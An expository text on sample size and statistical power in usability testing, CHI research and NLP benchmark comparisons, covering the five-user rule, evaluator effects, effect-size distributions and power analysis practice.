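Finally, the users must come from one population. Five buyers on an auction site won't reveal a problem that only sellers encounter. Nielsen himself wrote in a later article, as paraphrased in Experience Dynamics' *How many users should you test with in user testing?*, that the rule applies only if users are comparable.

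Law and Hvannberg checked some of these conditions with usability tests in four European countries. They found that users were not independent, that some problems were easier to detect than others, and that small samples inflated estimates of p, the average probability that a single user finds a given problem.

Most of these objections don't apply when the formula is used to estimate the chance of seeing a single problem, because that doesn't require knowing the total number of problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* recommends a similar reading. A problem that affects 31% of users on the given tasks has an 84% chance of appearing at least once in a test with five users. For a problem that affects 10% of users, the same chance requires about 18 users.

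### Tests of the rule

Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported on tests of websites in "Five Users Is Nowhere Near Enough" (2001). According to Spool's firm, UIE, the first five users of an online music shop revealed only 35% of the problems. The team estimated that the site had more than 600 problems and that finding them all would take about 90 tests. Some serious problems first appeared with the later users. Syntagm (2001), a usability consultancy, adds that 18 users found less than half of the predicted total.

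These figures are hard to reconcile if the 35% is a share of all 600 problems. By the formula, a test that finds 35% of the problems after five users should find 79% after 18. The 35% is more likely a share of the problems that the 18 users found, in which case the first five found less than a fifth of the estimated total. That total is an extrapolation, so the exact share is uncertain, but p was clearly far below 0.31.

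UIE attributes the difference to the complexity of shopping sites. Syntagm attributes it to the tasks, which were well defined in traditional usability tests. Both explanations seem plausible, because visitors who explore a large site in their own way will see different pages and therefore different problems.

Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people on a time-sheet program and counted their departures from the best path through each task. She then drew 100 random sets of each size from the 60, as Human Factors International describes. Sets of five found 85% of the problems on average, almost exactly what Nielsen and Landauer's average p would predict, but one set found 99% and another only 55%. With ten users, the average rose to 95% and the worst set found about 80%. With 20, the worst set found 95%.

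Faulkner's result is the more troubling one for anyone who relies on the rule, even though her average supports it. A team that tests five people gets one set and can't tell whether it is the set that found 99% of the problems or the one that found 55%. Her 60 users also worked on a single program, so her average is weak evidence of how much five users would find on a shopping site.

The number of tasks in a usability test may matter more than the number of users. Human Factors International also describes an analysis of professional teams' tests in which the number of tasks was a better predictor of how many problems a team found than the number of users was.

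### Repeated rounds of fixing

Nielsen defends the five-user rule mainly by arguing that a team should run several small tests and repair the interface after each. If the repairs work and cause no new problems, three rounds of five users will find as many of the original problems as one test of 15. The later rounds also show whether the repairs worked and what new problems they introduced. It then matters much less whether the first five users found 84% or 55% of the problems, because later rounds can find those they missed.

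For product development this is a good argument, though it is weaker for rare problems. With a p of 0.10, about a fifth of the problems will remain undetected after all 15 users. That matters less if the rare problems are also the minor ones, but findings on this differ. Virzi found that users revealed severe problems sooner. James Lewis, whose data came from the office suite in Nielsen and Landauer's collection, found no link between severity and discovery, according to Frick, Dodge and colleagues.

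The defence doesn't apply to measurement. If one of five users fails a task, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. If five people try two systems and all prefer B, the two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so a study of that size can't show a significant preference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Frick and colleagues note that researchers adopted the discovery model to find problems, not to judge how effective a product is.

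Formative evaluation looks for ways to improve a system, while summative evaluation judges how good the system is. *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2019) examined 182 evaluations in 82 papers on interactive data-analysis tools. It concluded that researchers extensively use methods for summative evaluation even though some of those methods are suitable only for formative or exploratory work.

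### Damaged merchandise

Sample sizes meant for finding problems had entered research much earlier, in experiments that compared usability methods. *Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998) reviewed five of the most influential: *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991), *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992), and papers by Karat and colleagues (1992), Desurvire and colleagues (1992), and Nielsen and Phillips (1993). Some of them compared user tests with inspection methods such as heuristic evaluation and the walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task step by step and look for places where a user would have trouble.

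| Study | People per group | Some of Gray and Salzman's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffries and colleagues | 3 to 6 | No statistical tests; two groups worked as single teams; two evaluators already knew the software |
| Karat and colleagues | 6 for each method and system | Analysis ignored differences between participants; some conclusions went beyond the data |
| Nielsen (1992) | 14 to 31 | No statistical tests; counted every problem an evaluator named as real |
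| Desurvire and colleagues | 3 in each inspection group, 18 in the user test | Treated tiny differences as real; the same developers used two methods |
| Nielsen and Phillips | 10 to 20 | Compared experienced specialists with students doing coursework |

In a group of three, one unusually sharp evaluator can decide the result, which Gray and Salzman call the Wildcard effect. If two evaluators find 10 problems each and the third finds 20, the group averages 13.3. In a group of 20, the same person would raise the average only to 10.5. Desurvire and colleagues reported that specialists using heuristic evaluation named "almost twice as many" problems of certain kinds as specialists using a walkthrough, based on totals of five versus three and four versus two.

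Desurvire and colleagues justified groups of three by citing Nielsen's advice on how many evaluators an inspection needs. Gray and Salzman objected that a standard for the usability laboratory does not apply to experiments. Nielsen based his advice on much larger experiments, one with 34 evaluators and another with groups of 31, 19 and 14.

Their most important objection concerned construct validity, and larger groups would not have resolved it. Four of the five studies judged a method by how many problems its evaluators named. Some of those would be false alarms, features that look wrong to an expert but cause users no difficulty, so a method could win the comparison by producing more false alarms. The counts also left out the problems that everyone had missed.

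Gray and Salzman knew of only one attempt to check whether the problems reported in heuristic evaluation affect performance. Robert Bailey and colleagues built several versions of a system that Molich and Nielsen had used to demonstrate the method. Performance improved when Bailey's group fixed two problems seen in user tests, but no later version improved it further, including one that fixed all 29 problems reported in the heuristic evaluation. They repeated the experiment with a graphical interface and 43 reported problems and got the same result. Gray and Salzman thought this suggested that heuristic evaluation may produce many more false alarms than hits, though they worried that total task time was too crude a measure.

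Another reason for caution, which Bailey and colleagues did not raise, is that only five users tried each version. A comparison of two groups of five has 80% power only if the difference is at least about two standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

In one case, user tests confirmed 17 of the 40 core problems that evaluators had named. Nielsen argued that the other 23 were real rather than false alarms, and that the particular users in the test were unable to reveal them. That may be true, but it makes a heuristic evaluation very hard to refute unless someone tests the users who are supposed to have the problems.

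Gray and Salzman's review shows that the conclusions of the five papers lacked support, but not that they were wrong. The two chose the papers for their influence, so the review does not estimate how common such faults were. As an example of that influence, Nielsen later cited the study by Jeffries and colleagues as independent confirmation that heuristic evaluation is efficient, although the specialists in that study had reviewed the interface without his list of principles.

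### The replies

Gray and Salzman received some objections before publication. An anonymous reviewer attacked them for treating everything in a paper's conclusions as a claim about its data, when such sections often contain advice to practitioners. They replied that advice from experience is welcome if authors label it as such. Others suggested that bad information is better than none. Gray and Salzman said they did not understand this argument, and that as practitioners they would rather rely on their own expert judgment.

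Mackay's reply, *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, largely supported the critique. She expected some readers to dismiss it as a blind application of laboratory standards to field studies, and she agreed that laboratory methods often work badly outside the laboratory. Because no single study can deal with every threat to validity, she still asked for replication and for triangulation, in which researchers measure the same thing with different techniques.

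In one of her own experiments, users of a text editor received tips, some relevant to what they were doing and others effectively random. They learned the commands equally well with both kinds, which suggested that an intelligent tutor was unnecessary. Yet all but one said they enjoyed the relevant tips and disliked the random ones. Using only one of these measures would have led to a different decision about what to build.

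### Evaluators who watch the same tape

Researchers comparing usability methods had often treated user testing as the standard for judging other methods. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, examined whether it deserved that role. Four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped sessions, so differences between their lists came from the evaluators, not the users. Of the 93 problems they reported in total, only 20% were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% were detected by just one. Agreement was better for severe problems, with 41% detected by all four and 22% by just one.

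The result undermines the usual explanation of the formula, because the probability p depends on the observer as well as the user. The five-user rule sets only the number of users, so a team can follow it and still have a sample of one observer.

Researchers usually measure this evaluator effect as any-two agreement, which is the number of problems both evaluators in a pair report divided by the number at least one of them reports, averaged over all pairs. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports that Hertzum and Jacobsen found values between 5% and 65% across several methods. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* gives an average of about 17% when little is the same between evaluators. The lowest average, 4%, came from the first of Rolf Molich's comparative studies, in which several professional teams evaluated the same product.

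These figures are far below what the five-user rule implies. If two teams each independently found 84% of the problems, they would have 72% of their combined findings in common. An agreement of 17% corresponds to teams that each find about 29% of the problems, and an agreement of 4% to teams that each find about 8%.

This calculation assumes that the teams report only real problems and that reports of the same problem are correctly matched, but neither assumption is safe. Only one of the studies compared in MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* defined what counted as a match between two descriptions. Strict matching and false alarms will both make agreement look low. Low agreement therefore shows that the reports are unreliable, but not whether evaluators miss real problems or name imaginary ones. Gray and Salzman had said the field could not answer that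 question.

In a later study by Molich (2003), the teams reported 340 problems, of which only nine appeared in more than half of the reports and 205 appeared in just one. Robert Hoekman's List Apart article *The Myth of Usability Testing* used these numbers to argue against relying on usability tests. In a passage quoted in Ignore the Code's *Usability Testing* (2009), Hoekman reasons that a company would have to hire every team to learn of all 61 serious or critical problems. This is a strong argument against using one team's list as the truth when validating another method, but a poor one against testing to improve a product, since a company can benefit from fixing ten serious problems without knowing about the other 51.

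Molich's studies also cast doubt on the ranking of methods. Creative Bloq's *The top 5 usability testing myths* reports that three of the studies found no significant difference in quality between usability tests and expert reviews, and that the reviews were slightly better and cheaper. However, the teams varied so much that a real difference between the methods would be hard to detect.

### Evaluation by rule

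By 2008 some prominent HCI researchers thought the field did too much evaluation of the wrong kind. In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) objected to evaluation done "by rule" rather than "by thought". They had advocated and practised usability evaluation for decades, and they still recommended it for many purposes. Later papers cite the essay on reviewers' dislike of replication.

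They complain that testing an early design can lead a team to drop a good idea or spend its time on details that will soon change. A rough sketch of a new interface has many faults, and people who try it will notice those faults before they see its promise. A usability test of a radical invention also misses how people might adopt it over several years.

Greenberg and Buxton see a different weakness in research papers. An author who has invented an interaction technique looks for a task on which it beats the old one. Almost any technique will do so on some task, so the experiment shows only that such a task exists and is weak evidence about the technique in general. A more severe test would seek out the conditions in which the technique is likely to fail. Replications could do that, but they say reviewers typically respond that "it has been done before".

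Much of Greenberg and Buxton's argument rests on their experience of serving on conference committees. They also cite Louise Barkhuus and Jennifer Rode's analysis of 24 years of CHI papers. It found that almost all accepted papers had come to include an evaluation, and about 70% of the evaluations were quantitative. Papers about evaluation methods had nearly disappeared. Greenberg and Buxton infer that authors choose the method reviewers prefer and then look for a question that fits it.

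*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* (2011) describes research that assesses usability methods as having been "in crisis for over a decade", with fewer such papers at conferences like CHI. Harsh criticism may have discouraged people from comparing methods, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation. The comparisons that did appear still had the old faults. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods* (2010) lists seven, including a focus on which method wins and the assumption that the problems evaluators report are real.

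## Participant numbers and power in CHI studies

The experiments that compared usability methods had between three and 31 people in a group. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) reviewed all 465 manuscripts from CHI 2014 to find out what sample sizes were usual across HCI. The 423 manuscripts that reported research with participants contained 606 separate studies. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000 (a count of Twitter users), with a median of 18. The most common size was 12, found in a tenth of the studies, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. Twenty-eight user studies, 11 of them experiments, did not report how many people took part.

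### Sample sizes by setting and method

Caine excluded 41 studies with extreme sample sizes and compared the rest. Sample size differed most between in-person and remote studies.

| Average number of participants | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| All studies (median in brackets) | 18 (15) | 197 (77) |
| Ethnographies | 6 | none |
| Interviews | 16 | 15 |
| Usability tests | 16 | 148 |
| Within-subjects experiments | 17 | 252 |
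| Between-subjects experiments | 26 | 236 |
| Surveys | none | 371 |

Interview studies were equally small in both settings, presumably because each interview takes up a researcher's time in either one. In person, between-subjects experiments had only nine more participants on average than within-subjects ones, although they typically need about four times as many to be equally sensitive.

Studies that acknowledged funding had no more participants than those that didn't, and in-person samples were about as large in full papers as in four-page "notes". In-person studies from papers that won a best-paper award averaged 11 participants, against 18 for papers without an award. The award-winning papers included only 18 in-person studies, but small samples evidently did not prevent a paper from winning.

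It is unclear why so many studies use 12 participants. Researchers may choose the number for convenience, regardless of the size of the effect, because 12 divides evenly by two, three, four and six, which makes it easier to vary the order of conditions, and because one researcher can see about that many people in a week or two.

### "Too small" and "the usual number"

Caine warns against rejecting a paper because its sample is "too small" without saying what it is too small for. There is no threshold above which a sample becomes large enough, and each extra participant adds slightly less precision than the one before. Going from 11 people to 12 narrows a confidence interval by about 4%, and going from 29 to 30 narrows it by less than 2%. A reviewer can fairly object, for example, that a study had only a 35% chance of detecting the difference being tested. Caine suspects that reviewers sometimes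 complain about sample size when they dislike a paper for reasons they cannot or will not explain, but she takes this idea from medical research and had no data on CHI reviewers.

The other mistake is to treat the usual sample size as a justification for a new study's sample size. If earlier researchers recruited 12 people because they could only afford 12, their budget is no reason for another team to do the same. Caine offers her figures as context and recommends that researchers who plan statistical tests do a power analysis. For populations that are hard to reach, such as surgeons and astronauts, she repeats the usual advice to report both the number of participants the analysis required and the number recruited.

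Caine reports how large the samples in CHI papers were, but does not count how many papers chose their sample size in each way. Her figures therefore do not establish that CHI papers often rely on local standards, although *PowerMeter* (Martius, Struck and colleagues, 2026) cites them for that claim.

### What samples of this size can detect

Whether these samples were adequate for statistical tests depends on how small a difference they could detect. In a between-subjects experiment with two groups of n people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 so that four studies in five reach it. With 25 people per group, the standard error is 0.28, so the smallest detectable d is about 0.8.

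If every participant tries both systems, the standard error becomes √(2(1 − r)/n), where r is the correlation between participants' scores on the two systems. When r is 0.5, this equals 1/√n. With 12 people and a correction for small samples, this gives the detectable d of 0.89 mentioned earlier.

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 requires 64 people per group, or 34 people if each person tries both systems. The table shows the same calculation for typical CHI samples, assuming two conditions, a two-sided t-test and r = 0.5.

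| Design | Participants | Smallest d detected with 80% power | Power if d is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-subjects | 12 (most common size, 2014) | 0.89 | 35% |
| Within-subjects | 17 (in-person average, 2014) | 0.72 | 49% |
| Within-subjects | 28 (about the median, 2019–2023) | 0.55 | 72% |
| Between-subjects | 26 (in-person average, 2014) | 1.15 | 23% |
| Between-subjects | 50 (median, 2019–2023) | 0.81 | 41% |

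A within-subjects study with 17 participants has a power of about 0.87 to detect a large effect (a d of 0.8). Caine gives a lower figure of 0.49 and concludes that many CHI studies could not reliably detect even large effects, but 0.49 is the power for a d of 0.5, which is conventionally a medium effect. Her conclusion does hold for the in-person between-subjects experiments, whose average sample is much too small to reliably detect a d of 0.8.

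All these rows assume a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess. A person's pointing speed probably correlates much more strongly between sessions, so a dozen people may be plenty for comparing two mice. A person's opinions of two chat assistants may correlate less.

### Effect sizes at CHI from 2019 to 2023

The usefulness of a study that can detect only a d of 0.8 or more depends on how large effects in HCI are. In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) collected the effect sizes reported in five years of CHI papers. Of 3,724 papers, 1,692 contained statistical tests, and 599 of those gave effect sizes that the team could convert to a common scale.

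The median sample in these papers was 50 for between-subjects designs and 28.5 for within-subjects designs. Both are higher than Caine's median of 18, but this is weak evidence that samples have grown, because her count included interviews and ethnographies, while these medians cover only papers with usable statistics. The medians varied widely by research area. In virtual reality, where each participant needs a headset and a supervisor, they were 32 for between-subjects designs and 21.5 for within-subjects designs. In security and privacy, they were 244 and 437.

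Ortloff and colleagues split the distribution of effects into thirds and took the median of each third as the typical small, medium or large effect, giving larger studies more weight. These values of d were 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09 for between-subjects designs, and 0.19, 0.52 and 1.38 for within-subjects designs. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's conventional values, which most researchers use, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The medium effects reported at CHI are therefore close to Cohen's value, but the large effects are well above his.

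If the medium values were the true effects, a within-subjects study of median size would have about 75% power, which is nearly adequate. A between-subjects study of median size would have about 33% power. The between-subjects study would need an observed d of at least 0.57 to reach significance, so every significant result in the right direction would overestimate the true effect of 0.44.

These values are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The team converted all effects to correlations and back, using correction factors from a simulation study. The medium between-subjects effect is a correlation of 0.27, which becomes a d of 0.44 with the correction and 0.56 without it. If d were 0.56, the median between-subjects study would have about 49% power.

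The values also come from what authors chose to report, so using them in a power calculation is risky. Ortloff and colleagues recommend using them as a starting point and adding a buffer, particularly for research areas with few papers.

### What the language model missed

The 1,692 papers were too many to read closely, so the team used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the statistics. To test it, one researcher extracted them by hand from 25 papers, which contained 130 effect sizes of the kinds the team needed. GPT-4o extracted 86 of these correctly and two more without their minus signs, which didn't affect the analysis because it ignored direction. The model missed the other 42 (32%), but every value it returned had the correct magnitude.

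That last result comes from only 88 values in 25 papers, and the full set did contain errors. Automatic checks flagged 235 effect sizes for manual inspection, and the team removed 34 of them as wrong. It removed another 43 values because they were mathematically impossible, though some of these may have been mistakes in the original papers.

The model's misses were probably not random, so they may have introduced bias. Missing a third of its targets at random would only have reduced precision somewhat. Of the 42 missing values, 23 appeared only in tables. Authors tend to put every result in a table and discuss the interesting ones in the text, so a model that extracts values better from text than from tables may collect too many large effects.

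The model was worse at sample sizes, getting 12 wrong out of the 61 it could have got right, usually because it missed that a test used only some of the participants. It also confused types of test, and the type of test was the main clue to whether a design was within-subjects or between-subjects. The team could not assign about a fifth of all effect sizes to a design and counted them as within-subjects.

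Incomplete reporting is probably a bigger problem than incomplete extraction. The 25 hand-checked papers gave no effect size for 438 of their 528 tests. Extraction cannot recover the missing effect sizes, and many of these tests were probably not significant.

### Why smaller studies report larger effects

Larger studies in the collection tended to report smaller effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.29 for between-subjects designs (95% interval −0.38 to −0.19) and −0.24 for within-subjects designs (−0.34 to −0.14). An earlier analysis of 447 psychology papers found a stronger correlation of −0.48.

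Selection for significance could explain why smaller studies report larger effects. With 12 people per group, a result is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.85, while with 100 per group, 0.28 is enough. If researchers report effect sizes mainly for significant results, or journals and conferences mainly accept such results, the effects reported from small studies will mostly be large. Ortloff and colleagues mention both possibilities.

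But the same correlation could arise in a literature with no selection at all. Researchers who expect a dramatic effect have good reason to recruit fewer people. Research areas differ too: security and privacy combines large, often online samples with fairly small effects, and pooling it with laboratory work on headsets could create a negative correlation even if nobody in either area exaggerated anything. (Ortloff and colleagues found no clear pattern across areas, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.)

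There is also an arithmetical reason, which the paper does not discuss. The team used absolute values, so chance differences in either direction count as effects. If two systems were equal and researchers published every result, studies with 12 people per group would still report an average d of about 0.33, and studies with 100 per group about 0.11.

Errors in the extracted sample sizes, by contrast, weaken the measured correlation, so the true one may be stronger than −0.29. Even then, nobody could say how much of it is due to exaggeration. Repeating a set of small studies with large samples would test this directly. Hornbæk and colleagues described one such replication, on reading graphs, but HCI has few others.

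### Thirty participants by default

Until recently, few researchers at CHI calculated power in advance. Eiselmayer and colleagues, as cited by Ortloff and colleagues, found a power analysis in 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers, or about 1%. Vankelecom and colleagues found one in 30% of the most recent psychology articles they reviewed. An earlier review by Ortloff's group found one in 5 of 54 papers on security research with software developers. Twenty of the quantitative studies in that review gave enough detail for the reviewers to calculate power, and 11 of those 20 could not reliably detect even a large effect.

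Power analyses appear in HCI papers from 2026, but the way researchers fill them in can make them close to a formality. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had people click on targets with the same ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions: no support, "predictive AI", and AI that supposedly read signals from the body. To choose a sample size, the team entered a medium effect (f = 0.25) and 80% power into G*Power, a free program for power analysis, and used its default settings, which gave 28 participants.

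Cohen's f is the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With two conditions, f is half of Cohen's d, so f = 0.25 corresponds to d = 0.5. With three conditions, f = 0.25 means that the highest and lowest averages differ by 0.53 to 0.61 standard deviations. For f = 0.25, 80% power and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's scores, the program always returns 34 people for two conditions and 28 for three, regardless of the study's topic.

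None of the inputs to the calculation come from the subject being studied. The mouse study would have needed more than 40 people if the correlation were 0.2, and about a dozen if it were 0.8. If f were 0.1, which Cohen called small, the number would be about 160. The paper describes the medium effect as a conservative target because there was little comparable earlier work. But that makes the effect's size uncertain, so a conservative target would be a smaller effect. Ortloff, Grohs and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Qualitative Study on How Usable Security and HCI Researchers Judge* that Cohen himself cautioned against using his values indiscriminately.

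The paper also assumed a single effect size for all eight hypotheses. Participants' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a 7-point scale when they heard that the mouse used AI, an effect large enough to detect with far fewer than 28 people. Three other hypotheses predicted no significant difference in error rate, in pointing performance, or in how well a standard model of pointing fitted the data. The paper marks all three as supported because the tests were not significant, with a note that this does not confirm that there was no difference. The note is correct, and it makes the word "supported" hard to defend, since a smaller study would have been even more likely to produce nonsignificant results.

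Confidence intervals in the original units are more informative here. If scores correlate at 0.5, the interval for the effect of the "predictive AI" label on throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy, runs from about −4% to +5%, which is fairly convincing evidence that the label has no important effect on throughput. For the error rate, which was 9.0% without the label and 8.2% with it, the interval runs from about 2.1 percentage points fewer errors to 0.5 more. A fall from 9% to 7% might well matter to someone selling computer mice, so the effect on errors remains an open question, even though both results come from the same participants and the same power analysis.

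Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, also assumed f = 0.25. They calculated that they needed 30 participants for 95% power with six conditions. Participants looked at real and AI-generated faces with correct, incorrect or no labels while the team recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The power calculation was for a different analysis from the Bayesian models used in the paper, so the 95% figure is a poor guide to how precise those models' estimates could be.

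### Choosing the effect size

Instead of relying on a default, researchers can estimate an effect from earlier work. Ortloff and colleagues point out that CHI's preference for novelty often leaves researchers without closely related studies. Pilot studies could help a little, but authors rarely publish usable results from them. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*, examined 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot study and found detailed pilot findings in 22.3%. That figure is rough because a language model coded the papers, and its accuracy on related questions was only 53% to 73%. Even a well-reported pilot with six people gives a very noisy estimate of an effect.

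A better approach is to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter, which researchers call the smallest effect size of interest. This does not require knowing the true effect. For example, a team might switch designs only for a gain of at least 10 points on the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Scores in the mouse study had a standard deviation of about 18, so 10 points is a d of 0.56, and a study in which each person uses both designs needs about 28 participants. If a 5-point gain would be enough to matter, the study needs just over 100. Readers can dispute a threshold of 10 points more easily than one of f = 0.25.

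The weakness of this approach is that researchers may find such judgments difficult, or choose whatever number justifies the sample they can afford. In surveys and interviews with 63 researchers at two conferences, Ortloff, Grohs and colleagues found that they judged results by their context and by who would be affected, but also by p-values and participant numbers. Some misread an effect size by applying the scale of a different measure. In the same paper, the team examined 80 papers on usable security and privacy from 2023. Of the 43 that reported a hypothesis test, 30 gave at least one standardised effect size or similar measure, but only four interpreted it in any depth or justified calling it small or large.

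Effect sizes are easy to misinterpret even with a larger sample. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 people chat with variants of a language model and rank their replies. Agreement between the rankings was close to zero, at 0.015 and 0.004 on a scale where 1 means that everyone ranks the variants alike. Agreement this low could mean that the differences were too subtle for users to perceive consistently, which is what the paper concludes. People with strong and opposite preferences would also produce it, and the paper mentions differing personal requirements as a second explanation.

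Martius and colleagues built PowerMeter to make these choices easier. It takes users through a power analysis step by step, has no default values, and accepts an expected difference in raw units such as seconds or points. It also plots how the required sample size changes with the assumed effect size. The team tested it with 60 computer science students, who planned a study from a written scenario. Each student used PowerMeter and either G*Power or ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then.

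Of the students who used PowerMeter, 73% got every graded setting right, compared with 48% of those who used G*Power. The paper reports 97% for ChatGPT, but it also reports that two of the 31 ChatGPT users ended up with the wrong test, which would make it 94%. The scenario gave students the correct significance threshold, power, and type of test, so the exercise mostly measured whether they could enter the settings they were given into a program.

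The team did not grade the effect size, the most important input, because they considered it the researcher's choice. ChatGPT often proposed a d of 0.5 and, when students asked for a reason, picked an arbitrary difference in scores that would produce it. Better software can prevent users from running a one-sided test when they need a two-sided one, but users still have to decide what difference is worth detecting.

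### Estimation and preregistration

Some critics would rather move away from significance testing. Kay, Nelson and Hekler argued in 2016 that Bayesian statistics suit HCI better, partly because they can give usable estimates from small studies. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of which effects are plausible before the study. Suppose researchers expect most effects in their area to lie between −1 and 1 and express this as a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a study with 25 people per group then observes a d of 0.8, the combined estimate is about 0.6, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.1. With 12 people per group and the same d, the estimate would be about 0.47, because a smaller sample moves it less from the prior.

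Using a Bayesian prior counteracts the exaggeration in small studies, and the result of one study can become the prior for the next. It doesn't add data, so the estimate can still have a wide interval. It also requires a prior that people trust. Ortloff and colleagues report work by Phelan and others in which researchers without a background in statistics found it hard to trust priors suggested by ready-made templates. A search for the term "Bayes factor" found only 13 Bayesian papers among the 1,692 quantitative CHI papers, but it would have missed Bayesian papers that only estimate effects.

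In their study of labelled faces, Mitrevska and colleagues chose Bayesian models because they wanted to argue that real and AI-generated faces produce the same brain response, and a non-significant test can't distinguish the absence of an effect from a lack of evidence. For one early response, the estimated difference was 0.01 microvolts, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11, which is good evidence that any difference is small. But the paper also reports that labels drew early attention, based on an estimate of 0.19 with an interval from −0.03 to 0.40. That interval includes zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best, and using Bayesian models did not prevent the paper from presenting it as a finding.

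Researchers can also plan for precision by choosing a sample large enough to make the confidence interval acceptably narrow. Mitrevska and colleagues did this for a preliminary online study in which people rated how artificial faces looked on a scale from 0 to 100. Assuming a standard deviation of 20, they calculated that about 40 ratings per face would give a margin of error of 6 points. They planned for 180 faces but report results for 320. Their 6,760 ratings come to about 21 per face, which gives a margin of about 9 points under the same assumptions.

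Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, does not change a study's power, but it makes it harder to try several analyses and report the best one. In the mouse study, average usability scores were 83 for both the plain mouse and the "predictive AI" mouse, and 73 for the one that supposedly read body signals. The standard test for comparing three averages found a significant difference (p = 0.02). Because the scores were not normally distributed, the team relied instead on a rank-based test, which found no significant difference (p = 0.10). Both tests are defensible, and a 10-point gap is large enough for the choice between them to matter. A preregistration settles such a case only if it includes the rule for switching tests.

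### When a dozen people are enough

Statistical power is irrelevant when researchers want to know what kinds of experience people have, as it was for the interviews in the SPHERE review. If a fifth of users share a difficulty, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 12 interviewees will have it, by the same formula as the five-user rule. Another 50 interviews would mostly repeat what the first 12 revealed. They would also leave the researcher less time to get a detailed account from each person, which is the purpose of interviewing.

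Caine recommends that qualitative researchers recruit until they reach saturation, the point at which new participants add no relevant information. The principle is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody can know beforehand when saturation will occur, which complicates budgets and ethics applications, and it is difficult to prove afterwards. Ortloff and colleagues used saturation in a qualitative part of their own project, reading CHI papers to see how authors interpret effect sizes. They stopped when five papers in a row showed no new approach, then checked five more. A run of five is weak evidence by itself, since it has a 59% chance of missing an approach used in 10% of papers. The total of 67 papers is stronger evidence, because even an approach used in only 5% of papers would have about a 3% chance of appearing in none of them.

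Small quantitative studies can also be defended on economic grounds. Caine cites Bacchetti and colleagues, who argue that small studies can yield more expected scientific value per dollar than large ones, and that research on a new technology may have to start with very few people. For a field that tries out many inventions, ten cheap studies may be a better investment than one expensive one, provided that somebody follows up the promising results. Caine therefore asks for small studies in particular to be replicated. Hornbæk and colleagues found a replication rate of 3%, and at that rate most small studies remain the only evidence on their question.

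## Statistical power in NLP experiments

In NLP the sample is often a set of test questions or sentences rather than people. Power still matters, because a few hundred questions give only an imprecise estimate of how a system would do on similar ones. NLP researchers had guides to significance testing well before 2020, but they paid little attention to power until Card and colleagues examined it. Their study covered three common kinds of comparison: accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers), automatic scores for translations, and human ratings.

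### Power by simulation

A simple vote between two systems has an exact formula for power. Many NLP experiments don't, so Card and colleagues estimate power with invented data:

1. Choose the statistical test. Assume a true effect, and a value for anything else that influences the test, such as how much scores vary.
2. Generate a data set of the planned size in which that effect is real.
3. Run the test on it, and record the p-value and the direction of the difference.
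4. Repeat this thousands of times with fresh data.
5. Count the runs in which the result is significant and in the right direction. Their share of all runs is the power.

The same runs also give the exaggeration ratio and the share of significant results with the wrong sign.

A power estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions, so Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible effect sizes. They advise against calculating power after an experiment from the observed effect, because the result adds no information beyond the p-value.

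### Why agreement between models matters

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a new model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one. Both models answer the same questions. Those that both get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell the models apart, and McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, ignores them. If only the new model is right on b questions and only the old one on c, the test statistic is

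(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84.

If the models agree on 90% of the 500 questions, they disagree on about 50, which will typically split 30 to 20. The test statistic is then 100/50, or 2, which is not significant. Significance requires a split of at least 32 to 18, a lead of 2.8 points, but the true lead is only 2 points. Card and colleagues estimate that this experiment has about 25% power and an exaggeration ratio of 1.9. With 2,000 questions, the typical split is 120 to 80, the power is nearly 80%, and the exaggeration ratio falls to 1.1.

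Greater agreement between the models also raises power. If they agree on 97.5% of the 500 questions, a 2-point lead means that the better model is right on about 11 of the 12 or so questions where they differ. Chance would rarely produce such a split, so 500 questions are enough to detect the lead.

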